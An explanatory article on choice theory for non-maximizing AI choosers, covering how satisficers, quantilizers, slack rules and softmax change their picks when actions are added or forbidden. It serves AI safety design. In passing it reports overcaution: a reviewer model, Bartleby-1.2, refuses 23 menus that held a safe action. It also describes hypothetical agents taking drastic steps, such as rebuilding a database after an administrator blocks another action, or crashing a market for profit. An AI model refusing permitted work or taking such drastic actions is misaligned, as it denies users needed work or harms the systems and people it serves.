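# How satisficers, quantilizers and other non-maximizing AI choosers respond when options are added or removed

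## What it means for a choice to depend on the menu

Choice theory studies how an agent's selection from a set of options changes when the set changes. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option makes the same choice when options it would not have taken are added or removed. AI safety researchers have proposed several kinds of agent that stop short of the highest score, because a machine that pushes a flawed score to its limit can do a lot of damage. Some of these agents choose differently when an option they would not have taken is removed.

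An imaginary AI agent looks after a company's slow database and scores three possible actions by the speed-up it expects from each. Rebuilding the database scores 90, adding an index (a lookup table that makes searches faster) scores 70, and purging old records scores 20. To keep the agent from always picking the top-scoring action, its designers have it discard every action that scores below the average of those available, then take whichever remaining action changes the least. The average is 60, so rebuilding and indexing both pass, and the agent adds the index. Now suppose an administrator who worries about lost data blocks the purge, which the agent had already ruled out. The average rises to 80 and the index no longer passes, so blocking one drastic action leads the agent to take another and rebuild the whole database.

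The set of options open to a chooser on one occasion is its *menu*. A *choice rule* is a procedure that fixes, for every menu, which options the chooser may pick or with what probability it picks each. Most of the rules that matter here work from a *score*, a number for each option that measures how good the option is by the designer's lights. The most familiar rule is *argmax*, which picks the option or options with the highest score. With M for the menu and s(x) for the score of option x:

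argmax(M) = { x in M : s(x) ≥ s(y) for every y in M }

If x scores at least as high as everything in menu M, it also scores at least as high as everything in any part of M that contains it, so x still has the top score after other options are deleted. This proof assumes that the scores don't change as the menu shrinks. The database agent's scores didn't change, but its passing mark did, because the mark was an average over the menu. This is an example of *menu dependence*, where the chooser treats two options differently because of which other options are present.

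### Choosers that stop short of the maximum

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score reaches a threshold. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s to explain how people and organisations choose when they can't find the best option. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of a *base distribution* of actions, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2016 to keep powerful AI systems from over-optimizing a goal that leaves out things people care about.

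MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's proposal, illustrates the worry with a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and which would crash the market if that helped. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it, so that strange schemes rarely come up however well they score. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that may escape a standard objection, which is that a satisficer could reach its threshold by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely do so if its base distribution gives such a bizarre action little probability.

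Standard game theory has argmax built in, which makes satisficers and quantilizers awkward to discuss. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) replaces argmax with a more general function. It represents a situation as a function from the agent's possible moves to outcomes, and the agent as a second function that takes the whole situation as input and returns the set of moves the agent finds acceptable. Argmax is one such function. Because the situation and the agent are separate parts of the model, a theorist can put a different agent into the same situation without changing anything else.

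Hedges and colleagues give the example of a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine, and mention a variant who orders the wine closest to the average price. On a list with bottles at $20, $30, $40 and $110, both guests order the $40 bottle. Removing the $110 bottle, which neither would have ordered, makes both switch to the $30 one. Hedges and colleagues point out that a theorist could still call the first guest a maximizer by inventing a preference for being second on the list. That preference would be about the list rather than the wine. No fixed ranking of the four bottles makes the $40 bottle the best of all four and the $30 bottle the best of the cheaper three.

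A rule can be "context-independent", as Hedges and colleagues use the term, and still be menu-dependent. They call a rule context-independent if the outcomes it approves depend only on which outcomes are attainable, and not on which moves lead to them. The guest who wants the second most expensive wine meets that definition because he looks only at the set of prices, but adding or removing a wine can still change his choice.

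Cleo Nardo brought this way of modelling agents to AI safety in November 2023 with *Game Theory without Argmax*, a pair of LessWrong posts. Nardo puts argmax, satisficers, rules that accept anything better than average, and a version of the quantilizer into one notation, so that readers can compare them directly. Nardo's quantilizer returns the set of actions the agent might take, while Taylor's gives each action a probability. Nardo also gives a reason to care about agents that do not maximize even if nobody sets out to build one. A neural network does not start its training as a maximizer, and Nardo expects it to pass through other kinds of agency before it becomes one, if it ever does. No experiment supports this conjecture, but the case for studying these rules does not depend on it, since designers have proposed some of them on purpose.

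### Three conditions with one name

The term *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) comes up often in the literature on behaviour like the database agent's. It refers to at least three different conditions, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" famous. He studied rules that combine individual voters' rankings into a single group ranking, and his condition compares two sets of ballots *over the same candidates*. If every voter ranks x against y the same way on both sets of ballots, the group must rank x against y the same way both times, even if voters rank z differently. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no such rule can meet this condition while also handling every possible set of ballots, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator.

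Arrow's own illustration of his condition caused confusion. He imagined an election in which a candidate dies after the polling, and wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. His example shortens the list of candidates while the voters' rankings stay fixed, whereas the condition varies the rankings and keeps the list fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and Bordes and Tideman took the contrary view in 1991. Either way, removing a candidate could not have caused a problem in Arrow's set-up, because the group forms one ranking and picks the highest-ranked feasible candidate, which is argmax again.

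The word "irrelevant" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a complaint from Gerry Mackie (2003) that uses the 2000 American presidential election. Arrow's condition requires the ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, which nobody minds, but also what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

The database agent and the wine drinkers violate *contraction consistency*, which requires that an option picked from a menu still be picked when other options are deleted. The condition involves a single chooser, with no voters or ballots. In work that descends from John Nash's theory of bargaining, it is called IIA. Arrow's name is also attached to a condition about deletion. *Arrow's choice condition* says that if any of the picked options remain after a deletion, the chooser picks exactly those from the smaller menu. Lahiri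 (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that Arrow's choice condition and Nash's IIA are formally equivalent for a rule that picks exactly one option from each menu. So a writer who cites "Arrow's independence condition" may mean a statement about ballots or one about deletion, and readers have to tell which from the context.

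The psychologist Duncan Luce gave the name its probabilistic meaning in 1959. *Luce's rule* applies to choosers that pick by chance, and it requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both:

P(a from M) / P(b from M) = P(a from N) / P(b from N)

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) call this condition IIA. It characterizes Luce's model of choice, in which each option has a fixed weight and its probability is its share of the total weight on the menu. Suppose an agent picks a 40% of the time, b 20% and c 40%. If c is removed, Luce's rule requires a to rise to two thirds and b to one third, because a must stay twice as likely as b. If all of c's share went to b instead, the agent would pick a 40% of the time and b 60%. This would violate Luce's rule but not contraction consistency, since a and b were both possible picks before the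 removal and both still are. Luce's rule is therefore often the more informative test for quantilizers and language models, which choose by chance.

### One election, two failures

The Borda count, a voting method, violates both Arrow's condition and contraction consistency, as an election with five voters can show. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. With two candidates, each voter gives 1 point to their first choice and 0 to their second.

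| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters rank A, B, C; two rank B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The same voters after C drops out | 3 | 2 | – | A |
| C stays; the last two voters now rank B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |

B is chosen from the larger menu but loses to A when C drops out, which breaks contraction consistency because B is still available. In the last row, no candidate drops out, but two voters move C from second place to third. This reverses the order of A and B even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B, which breaks Arrow's condition.

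Removing C and moving it to the bottom reverse the result for the same reason. Two ballots rank C between B and A, so each gives B two points more than A. Either change cuts that margin to one point. The other three ballots each give A one point more than B in every case, so B goes from leading A by one point overall to trailing by one.

The two changes match because the bottom row of the table translates the row above it into Arrow's framework, where the list of candidates never changes. The translation comes from Maskin (2024), *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, which treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. It works for the Borda count because a candidate at the bottom of every ballot is never ranked between two others.

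Other rules violate only one of the conditions. Suppose the returning officer counts the points once, with all three candidates present, and then gives the office to whoever has the most points among those still standing. B has 7 and A has 6 whether or not C withdraws, so removing C doesn't change the winner. But if the two voters demote C before the count, A still overtakes B, so the rule violates only Arrow's condition. A contrived rule does the reverse by copying the first voter's ballot when three candidates stand and the fifth voter's ballot when two do. Opinions about C never affect how this rule ranks A and B, so it meets Arrow's condition for each list of candidates. Yet A wins from the list of three, and B wins once C is gone.

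Maskin thinks it is right for the Borda count to violate Arrow's condition. A voter who places C between B and A gives some evidence of a wide gap between the two, and a voter who places C below both gives evidence of a narrower one. This follows from his assumption that an observer who has not yet seen the ballots has no reason to distinguish between the candidates. His weaker version of Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of two candidates to stay the same only if each voter keeps the two in the same order with the same number of candidates between them. The two voters in the table moved C from between A and B, so the weaker condition allows the group's ranking of A and B to flip. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous method that meets the weaker condition along with several axioms that nearly all voting methods satisfy.

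He adds that the weaker condition still excludes spoilers, but he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the winner when some voters move her from last place to first. C never comes first on any ballot, so C does not count as a spoiler, even though A wins without C and loses when C runs. The argument is a serious defence of using information about third options, but it does not guarantee that a choice stays the same when another option is deleted.

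### What theorems, arguments and experiments can settle

We know which rules are menu-dependent mostly from theorems. A proof such as the one for argmax covers every menu, and a single worked example like the five-voter election can refute a general claim. Both concern rules as written, and no theorem about a rule can establish whether a trained AI system follows it.

Whether menu dependence is a defect has to be argued, and Maskin's argument depends on his assumption about the observer. Someone who knows in advance that C is a near copy of B has reason to reject that assumption.

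Researchers can test actual choosers by offering people or language models the same two options with and without a third and counting the picks. Steverson and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, which confirmed several predictions of a model in which the brain scales the value of each option by the values of the others on offer. Such counts measure how much choices shifted, but several different rules can usually produce the same shift. Luce's rule is also hard to test when one option is rarely picked. If an agent chooses a 98 times in a hundred and b twice, the estimated ratio is 49 to 1, but if just one of the picks of a had gone to b instead, it would be about 32 to 1. In a small experiment, researchers can therefore find a change in the ratio, or miss one, by chance.

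## Which choice rules are unaffected by deleting options

Arrow in 1959 and the economist Amartya Sen in 1971 showed that the only rules that keep their picks when other options disappear are argmax rules. The argmax may use any ranking of the options, not only the score a designer had in mind. Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, calls the theorem a foundational result of economics.

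### Alpha, beta and Arrow's choice condition

Write C(M) for the set of options a rule may pick from menu M. It can contain several options, because a rule can leave ties open, but it is never empty. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, reads it as the options whose selection an observer cannot rule out. Let N be a smaller menu, made by deleting some of M's options. Contraction consistency, which Sen labelled *alpha*, is then:

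alpha: if x is in C(M) and x is also in N, then x is in C(N)

Under this condition, a chosen option that remains available is still chosen after other options are deleted. Border (2012) writes in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* that Chernoff proposed this condition for statistical decisions.

Alpha protects the options the rule picked, but it allows a deletion to promote an option the rule had rejected. Schenone has an example with three holiday destinations. Offered Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea, a traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels. Offered only Brussels and Korea, the traveller would accept either. (From Amsterdam and Brussels the traveller picks Amsterdam, and from Amsterdam and Korea either will do.) No surviving pick ever becomes a reject, so alpha holds. Yet taking Amsterdam away has made Brussels acceptable, even though Korea was there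 all along. Sen's expansion condition, *beta*, forbids this:

beta: if x and y are both in C(N), and y is in C(M), then x is in C(M)

Beta requires that if two options are both picks on a small menu, then on any larger menu containing it, either both are picks or neither is. The traveller breaks beta because Brussels and Korea are both picks from the menu of two, but only Korea is a pick from the menu of three.

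Arrow's choice condition covers both cases. With C(M) ∩ N for the picks from M that are still available in N:

if C(M) ∩ N is not empty, then C(N) = C(M) ∩ N

Under Arrow's condition, if any picks from a menu M remain in a smaller menu N, the picks from N are exactly those remaining picks. This is equivalent to alpha and beta together. Arrow's condition implies alpha because every pick from M that remains in N is a pick from N. It also implies beta. If x and y are picks from N and y is also a pick from M, then a pick from M remains in N, so every pick from N, including x, is a pick from M. Conversely, suppose alpha and beta hold and some pick y from M remains in N. By alpha, y and any other remaining picks from M are picks from N. By beta, any other pick x from N is also a pick from M, because y is a pick from both menus.

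Alpha and Arrow's condition come apart only when a rule leaves ties, as most rules that stop short of the maximum do.

### Why every rule that passes is argmax

A ranking with ties compares any two options, and we write x ≽ y when x ranks at least as high as y. The ranking is *transitive*, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The theorem covers rules that pick from every finite menu drawn from some set of options. Such a rule meets Arrow's choice condition exactly when there is a ranking with ties such that the rule always picks the top-ranked options on the menu.

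For one direction, suppose a rule always picks the top-ranked options, and deleting options from M leaves a smaller menu N that still contains a pick x. Every surviving pick is still top-ranked in N, because deletions only remove competitors. Any option z that is top-ranked in N ranks at least as high as x, which ranks at least as high as everything in M, so z was also top-ranked in M. The picks from N are therefore exactly the picks from M that survive.

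The harder direction starts from a rule that meets Arrow's condition and has to find the ranking.

1. Build the ranking out of pairs. Let x ≽ y mean that x is a pick from the menu {x, y}. The rule has to pick something from each pair, so any two options compare in at least one direction.

2. Check that the ranking is transitive. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and offer all three options at once. If z is a pick from the three, delete x. A pick has survived, so the picks from {y, z} are exactly the surviving ones, and y is among them because y ≽ z. So y was a pick from the three as well. If y is a pick from the three, delete z, and the same reasoning shows that x was a pick too. Whatever the rule picks from the three, then, x is among the picks. Now delete y. Since x survives, it is a pick from {x, z}, which is what x ≽ z means.

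3. Show that every pick is at the top of the ranking. Take a pick x from any menu M and any other option y on it. Delete everything except those two. Since x survives, it is a pick from {x, y}, so x ≽ y.

4. Show that every option at the top is a pick. Let x be top-ranked in M, and let y be an option that the rule does pick from M. If they are the same option there is nothing to prove. Otherwise delete everything else. Since y survives, the picks from {x, y} are exactly the picks from M that remain. And x is one of them, because x ≽ y. So x was a pick from M.

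If the set of options is finite, we can turn the ranking into a numerical score by counting how many options each one ranks at least as high as. Some rankings of infinite sets can't be reproduced by any numerical score. Border's example ranks points on a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties.

Schenone's examples show two ways a rule can fail. The traveller's choices from pairs give Brussels ≽ Korea and Korea ≽ Amsterdam but not Brussels ≽ Amsterdam, so no transitive ranking fits them. In the second example, a shopper's choices from pairs do fit a transitive ranking, with apples first, bananas and kiwis tied, and dates last, but the shopper picks apples or dates when offered all four fruits. Testing the shopper only on pairs would not reveal this failure.

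### Why pairs and triples must be possible menus

The proof needs pairs to build the ranking and menus of three to rule out cycles. Border gives a small example without menus of three. A rule picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. These choices form a cycle, but if those pairs are the only menus, none is contained in another, so the rule can't violate Arrow's condition. Adding the menu {x, y, z} makes a violation unavoidable. If the rule picks x from all three, it should still pick x after y is deleted, but it picks z. Picking y or z from the three causes the same problem with a different deletion.

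A rule can pass a test for deleting options because it isn't defined on the menus where it would fail. Tyson quotes Herzberger's term for this, "gerrymandered satisfaction", and requires a rule to select from every menu.

Economists have worried about the requirement because shoppers rarely face menus of exactly two or three bundles of goods. Junnan He's *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (2012) replaces it with a weaker one, roughly that menus can be merged into larger menus and that every option is picked from some menu. One of the paper's examples has options a, b, c and d and no menus of two. Suppose a rule picks only a from {a, b, d}, only b from {b, c, d} and only c from {a, c, d}, which is a cycle. The cycle can be detected from the menu of all four, because any option the rule picks there is one it rejects in a smaller menu.

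This worry is less pressing for an AI designer who has the rule in code and can run it on any menu. It still applies to a trained system whose users give it only long menus.

### Deleting before or after the choice

Arrow's condition relates two ways of forbidding some of an agent's actions. Let F be the set of permitted actions. *Masking* deletes the forbidden actions and then applies the rule to the rest, giving C(M ∩ F). *Filtering* applies the rule to the full menu and then discards any forbidden picks, giving C(M) ∩ F. When N = M ∩ F, Arrow's condition requires masking and filtering to give the same result whenever at least one pick survives the filter.

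A designer can also use the theorem to determine when the order of operations can be ignored. If the rule is argmax for some ranking, masking and filtering agree on every menu where a pick survives. Under any other rule, they disagree for at least one menu and set of forbidden actions, even though a pick survives. Every deletion in the proof leaves exactly two options, so a rule that isn't argmax for any ranking must fail on some menu when all but two of its options are forbidden. A tester therefore needs to check only restrictions that leave two options.

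The database agent that discards below-average actions fails in this way. It still chooses the index when the purge is filtered out, but rebuilds the database when the purge is masked. When Amsterdam is banned, filtering leaves the traveller only Korea, while masking makes Brussels acceptable. In both cases, masking leads the chooser to accept an option it rejected from the full menu.

When a deletion removes every option the agent would have picked, masking and filtering give different results, even for argmax. An agent that maximizes speed-up would pick the rebuild. If an administrator forbids the rebuild, filtering leaves the agent with no pick, so it needs a further instruction, such as to stop. Under masking, the agent picks the index, its next-best action. Arrow's condition doesn't apply in this case, and whether it is safe for the agent to continue depends on what its next-best action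 is.

### Agents that choose by chance

An agent that picks at random needs a different version of filtering, because a forbidden pick on one draw doesn't mean a forbidden pick on the next. The natural version makes the agent draw again until its pick is permitted. Let r be the probability that a draw from M is forbidden. The agent can end up with a permitted option a on its first draw, or on its second after one rejection, and so on, so the chance that it ends up with a is

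P(a from M) × (1 + r + r² + …) = P(a from M) / (1 − r)

Since 1 − r is the probability that a draw is permitted, redrawing gives the ordinary conditional probability of a, given that the pick is allowed. Masking gives P(a from N), where N is the permitted part of the menu. With P(N from M) for the probability that a pick from M lies in N, the two agree exactly when

P(a from M) = P(a from N) × P(N from M)

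This equation is Luce's *choice axiom*, and it is equivalent to his rule of constant ratios. Dividing the equation for a by the one for b cancels P(N from M) and leaves the ratios equal. Conversely, if all the ratios stay the same, the probabilities on N must be the old ones multiplied by a common factor, which must be 1 / P(N from M) for them to add up to 1. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that the equivalence holds even when some options have zero probability, with the ratio condition applying wherever the ratio makes sense. Redrawing never ends if every permitted option has zero probability.

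*A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) extends the result to infinite menus, provided that whenever two menus overlap, the overlap is also a possible menu. Missing menus matter for random choice too.

The best-known rule that passes is *softmax*, which language models commonly use to turn scores into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. It gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

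P(a from M) = e^(s(a)/T) / (the sum of e^(s(b)/T) over every b in M)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is, and as T falls towards zero, softmax approaches argmax. If the database agent used softmax with T = 25, its scores of 90, 70 and 20 would give weights of about 36.6, 16.4 and 2.2.

| | Rebuild | Index | Purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 66.2% | 29.8% | 4.0% |
| Purge forbidden | 69.0% | 31.0% | – |
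| Rebuild forbidden | – | 88.1% | 11.9% |

The lower two rows are the same for masking and redrawing. When the purge is masked, the rebuild has 36.6 of the remaining 53.0 units of weight, or 69.0%. With redrawing, the rebuild's 66.2% of all draws is divided by the 96.0% that are permitted, which also gives 69.0%. Rebuilding stays about 2.2 times as likely as indexing because a deletion changes only the denominator, which is the same for both options.

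Softmax preserves the relative odds of the remaining options only if deleting an option leaves their scores unchanged. Rescaling the scores can look routine but make the agent menu-dependent. Suppose a designer divides every score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the menu, and sets T to 1. With the purge available, the gap is 70, and the agent is e^(20/70), or about 1.3, times as likely to choose rebuilding as indexing. Without the purge, the gap is 20, and the ratio rises to e, or about 2.7.

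Softmax doesn't maximize, since this agent purges records 4% of the time, but it still passes. This is consistent with Arrow and Sen's theorem, which concerns which options a rule *may* pick, because softmax may pick anything on the menu. In their terms, it is argmax for a ranking in which all options tie. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a random rule meets Luce's axiom exactly when a ranking with ties first selects the top options on the menu and fixed weights then determine how likely each of those is to be chosen. For instance, an agent that rules out irreversible actions whenever a reversible one is available, and applies softmax to the rest, would also pass.

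Luce had long described his axiom as a probabilistic form of Arrow's condition, while Ray wrote in 1973 that the axiom belonged in "a different category altogether". The two-stage result supports Luce, since Arrow's condition determines which options can be chosen, with conditional probability then setting how their probabilities change when other options are deleted.

A random agent can maximize on every draw and still behave differently under masking and redrawing. Suppose the database agent tosses a coin before each draw. On heads it ranks actions by speed, with rebuilding first, then indexing, then purging. On tails it ranks them by storage saved, which reverses the order. From the full menu it rebuilds half the time, purges half the time and never adds an index. If the purge is forbidden by masking, heads still leads to a rebuild but tails now leads to the index, so each happens half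 the time. Under redrawing, every tails produces a forbidden purge and another toss, so the agent always rebuilds. In Yang and Brandenburger's hierarchy, random mixtures of consistent choosers form a wider class than the rules that obey Luce's axiom. To obey the axiom, a mixture must meet an extra condition, which is essentially that masking and redrawing agree.

### A consistent ranking can be a bad one

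Passing these tests is no evidence that an agent ranks its options sensibly. Border imagines someone so afraid of odd numbers that they prefer $2 to $1,001, and $1,001 to $1. Their choices fit a ranking and pass every test above, as would the choices of an agent that always took the action with the lowest score. Menu dependence and bad values are separate faults, so a designer has to check for both.

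Forbidding an action can be harmful even when the choice rule satisfies Luce's axiom. The axiom fixes the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining options, so removing one option makes all the others more likely by the same factor, including any that are dangerous. In the softmax table, forbidding the rebuild nearly triples the chance of a purge, from 4.0% to 11.9%, even if the purge is the worst action on the menu.

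The theorems also assume that the chooser's view of the options stays fixed when the menu changes, but a real agent may learn something from a deletion. If an administrator blocks the purge, the agent might infer that the company values its old records, and score the rebuild lower because a rebuild could lose them. Its choice might then change even though it maximizes a score both before and after the deletion.

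Some writers would exempt cases like this because they think alpha and beta cover only deletions that leave the agent's information about the options unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* warns that this exemption may be hard to apply without using something like alpha and beta to decide which cases qualify. Any counterexample could then be explained away as learning. This is less of a risk when a tester can read the agent's scores directly. A lower score for the rebuild after the block would show that the agent had changed its assessment. If the scores stayed the same but the choice changed, as happened with the averaging agent, the choice rule caused the change.

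## Satisficers, slack rules and rules that compare options with the whole menu

How a non-maximizing rule sets the standard an option has to meet usually determines whether the rule is menu-dependent. The standard can be a fixed number, or it can depend on the best available option or on all the available options. In the table, "yes" means that a rule meets the condition on every menu, and "no" means that it fails on at least one.

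| Rule | What sets the standard | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | A fixed threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Slack rule | The best score on the menu | Yes | No |
| Tyson's satisficing | The menu, often more loosely when it is larger | No | Yes |
| Better-than-average rule | Every score on the menu | No | No |
| Minimax regret | The best payoff in each possible state of the world | No | No |

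### A fixed threshold, and what happens when nothing reaches it

Suppose the database agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 60. It accepts the rebuild (90) and the index (70) and rejects the purge (20). If an administrator blocks the purge, the threshold is still 60 and the agent accepts the same two actions.

The designer also has to decide what the agent does when no option reaches the threshold. One fallback is to take the best of what is available. A satisficer with this fallback is an argmax rule, because it maximizes the score capped at the threshold t:

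C(M) = { x in M : min(s(x), t) ≥ min(s(y), t) for every y in M }

With the cap, the rebuild and the index both count as 60 and tie for first. An option's capped score doesn't depend on the menu, so the rule meets Arrow's choice condition. But if every available option scores below 60, the cap changes nothing and the satisficer picks the highest score, as an ordinary maximizer would. So if the administrator blocks both the rebuild and the index, the agent purges the records.

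Another fallback is to accept every option when none qualifies. This rule is also argmax, applied to a score that is 1 for options above the threshold and 0 for those below it. It never requires the highest original score, but once the acceptable options are removed, it may choose the worst of the rest.

The agent could also do nothing when no option scores at least t. The rule is then C(M) = { x in M : s(x) ≥ t }, which can be empty. Each option passes or fails on its own, so for any set F of permitted actions, C(M ∩ F) = C(M) ∩ F. Masking and filtering therefore agree even when no pick survives, which isn't true of the other two fallbacks. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the task. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

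*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes Bartleby-1.2, a small model with this kind of fallback. It reviews actions that another agent proposes, rates each on four goals, and refuses the whole menu if every action falls below a fixed floor on at least one goal. In 80 tests where every proposed action was unacceptable, it refused all 80, while a baseline that had to choose an action refused none. Most of that difference comes from having the option to refuse, since a simpler baseline given that option also refused all 80. On 80 menus that included a safe action, Bartleby never approved an unsafe one, but it was overcautious and refused 23 times. Although the floors are fixed, the ratings are a neural network's estimates, and an error can put a good action below a floor.

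### A fixed threshold on an average

A rule with a fixed threshold can still depend on the menu if the threshold applies to an average over the options instead of to each option. One example is SITAlign, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) presents as satisficing for language models. SITAlign steers a model's output while the model generates it, maximizing one score, such as helpfulness, and keeping another, such as harmlessness, above a threshold.

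The thresholds are fixed numbers that don't change with the options available on a particular occasion. In the experiments in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, they were −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. The harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless. The researchers settled on values at which SITAlign's responses won or tied against a baseline model's half the time.

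Those options are tokens, the words or word fragments that could come next. SITAlign samples ten candidates, estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be after each, and draws one at random. The threshold applies to the expected harmlessness of the draw, so a token below the threshold can still come up if safer tokens make up for it. The exact solution of this problem gives token z the probability

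P(z) ∝ P₀(z) × e^((h(z) + λ·g(z)) / β)

where P₀ is the base model's probability, h is helpfulness, g is harmlessness and β controls how far SITAlign may move away from the base model. The weight λ is zero if the average already meets the threshold, and otherwise just large enough to bring the average up to it.

Because λ depends on which tokens are available, so do the odds between any two of them. Take three tokens that are equally likely under the base model and equally helpful, with harmlessness scores of −11, −13 and −15, and let β be 1:

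| | Token A (−11) | Token B (−13) | Token C (−15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three available | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | −12 |
| C removed | 50% | 50% | – | −12 |

With C available, SITAlign has to favour A to keep the average at −12. Without C, an even split between A and B meets the threshold. Removing the most harmful token therefore nearly doubles the chance of choosing the next most harmful one. If SITAlign instead kept C on the menu and redrew whenever C came up, B would have a 30.3% chance. SITAlign approximates λ in practice, so its real probabilities would differ somewhat, but the approximation also depends on the sampled tokens.

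### Taking the first acceptable option

Simon's satisficer goes through the options in order and stops at the first one that is good enough. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies rules of this kind, which pick one option from an ordered list. Its satisficer takes the first acceptable option, or the last one on the list if none is acceptable.

If the index comes first on the list, followed by the rebuild and the purge, a satisficer with a threshold of 60 adds the index, and it still does so if the rebuild, the purge or both are deleted. Rubinstein and Salant prove that deleting unchosen options never changes a list rule's choice exactly when the rule always takes a top-ranked option from a fixed ranking with ties and, for each group of tied options, either always takes the first on the list or always takes the last. The satisficer's ranking has two levels, acceptable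 and unacceptable. It takes the first acceptable option, or the last option on the list if none is acceptable.

An equivalent property is that splitting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. A designer can therefore let such an agent work through a long list in batches, as long as the order stays the same.

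Under a first-acceptable rule, a new option near the top of the list can still change what a satisficer chooses. Suppose someone inserts an acceptable action that scores 61 ahead of the actions that score 70 and 90. The agent takes it without considering the other two. This breaks no condition about unchosen options, because the agent chose the new one. A maximizer would have switched to the new action only if it scored more than 90. Anyone who controls the order of a satisficer's list therefore has a lot of influence over the outcome, even if they can only add mediocre options.

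Under other list rules, options that aren't chosen can affect the choice. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, the chooser goes through the list until an option is worse than the one before it, then takes the earlier one. On a list with scores 3, 5, 4 and 9, this chooser takes the 5. If the 4 is removed, the scores never fall, and the chooser takes the 9.

Sensitivity to order may be hard to avoid in simple rules. In later work, Salant models a decision procedure as an automaton and measures its complexity by the number of internal states it needs. In this model, every rule simpler than maximizing utility shows framing effects, meaning that its choice depends on how the options are presented. The rules that make the best trade-off between a high score and low complexity are satisficers whose behaviour depends on the options they have already seen, and they favour options near the beginning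 or end of the list.

### Staying close to the best option

A slack rule accepts every option within a fixed distance d of the best score on the menu:

C(M) = { x in M : s(x) ≥ (the highest score in M) − d }

If three options score 5.8, 5 and 4.5 and the slack is 1, the threshold is 4.8 and only the first two are acceptable. If the best option is removed, the threshold drops to 4 and the option scoring 4.5 becomes acceptable too.

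Alpha holds because deleting an option can't raise the highest score, so it can't raise the bar. Beta fails in the example because the rule accepts both the 5 and the 4.5 from the menu of two, but only the 5 from the menu of three. Deleting rejected options never changes which options the rule accepts, because it always accepts the best option, which alone sets the bar.

This is less reassuring for an agent that must choose a single action. Suppose it picks the accepted option with the mildest side effects, and that the 5.8 has the worst side effects and the 4.5 the mildest. With all three options available, the agent accepts the 5.8 and the 5 and takes the 5. If an administrator blocks the 5.8, the agent accepts the 5 and the 4.5 and takes the 4.5. Removing an option it was never going to take has changed its choice, which violates alpha. A satisficer with the same tie-breaker meets alpha,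 at least under the best-available fallback, because it ranks options by capped score and then by side effects, and that ranking is the same for every menu.

The slack also makes the rule depend on the units of the scores. If the designer doubles every score and leaves the slack at 1, the scores become 11.6, 10 and 9, and only the best option passes. Doubling the scores doesn't change which option argmax picks.

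### Standards that tighten on smaller menus

In Tyson's account of satisficing, the threshold reflects how well the chooser can tell options apart. The main assumption is that a preference the chooser notices on a large menu is also noticeable on any smaller menu that contains both options, though a preference noticed on a small menu may be missed on a larger one. For example, a person comparing two phones may see clearly that one is better, but miss the same difference when the phones are listed on a page of forty.

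His example has four options w, x, y and z, with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are some of its menus:

| Menu | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | 1 | x, y, z |
| w, y, z | 2 | y, z |
| x, y, z | 3 | z |

Removing w, which the chooser had rejected, takes x and y out of the accepted set and leaves only z, the best option, so the rule violates alpha. For an AI agent with this rule, banning an action it had already ruled out would turn it from a mild chooser into a maximizer. Applying the rule to the full menu and filtering out w afterwards would leave x, y and z all acceptable.

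In place of alpha, Tyson requires a stronger form of beta, which he calls *strong expansion*. As long as a pick from the larger menu is still available, shrinking the menu can remove other available picks but never add new ones. Under the slack rule, by contrast, shrinking the menu can add picks but never removes one that is still available. A rule meets Arrow's choice condition if, as long as an old pick remains, shrinking the menu neither adds picks nor removes available ones.

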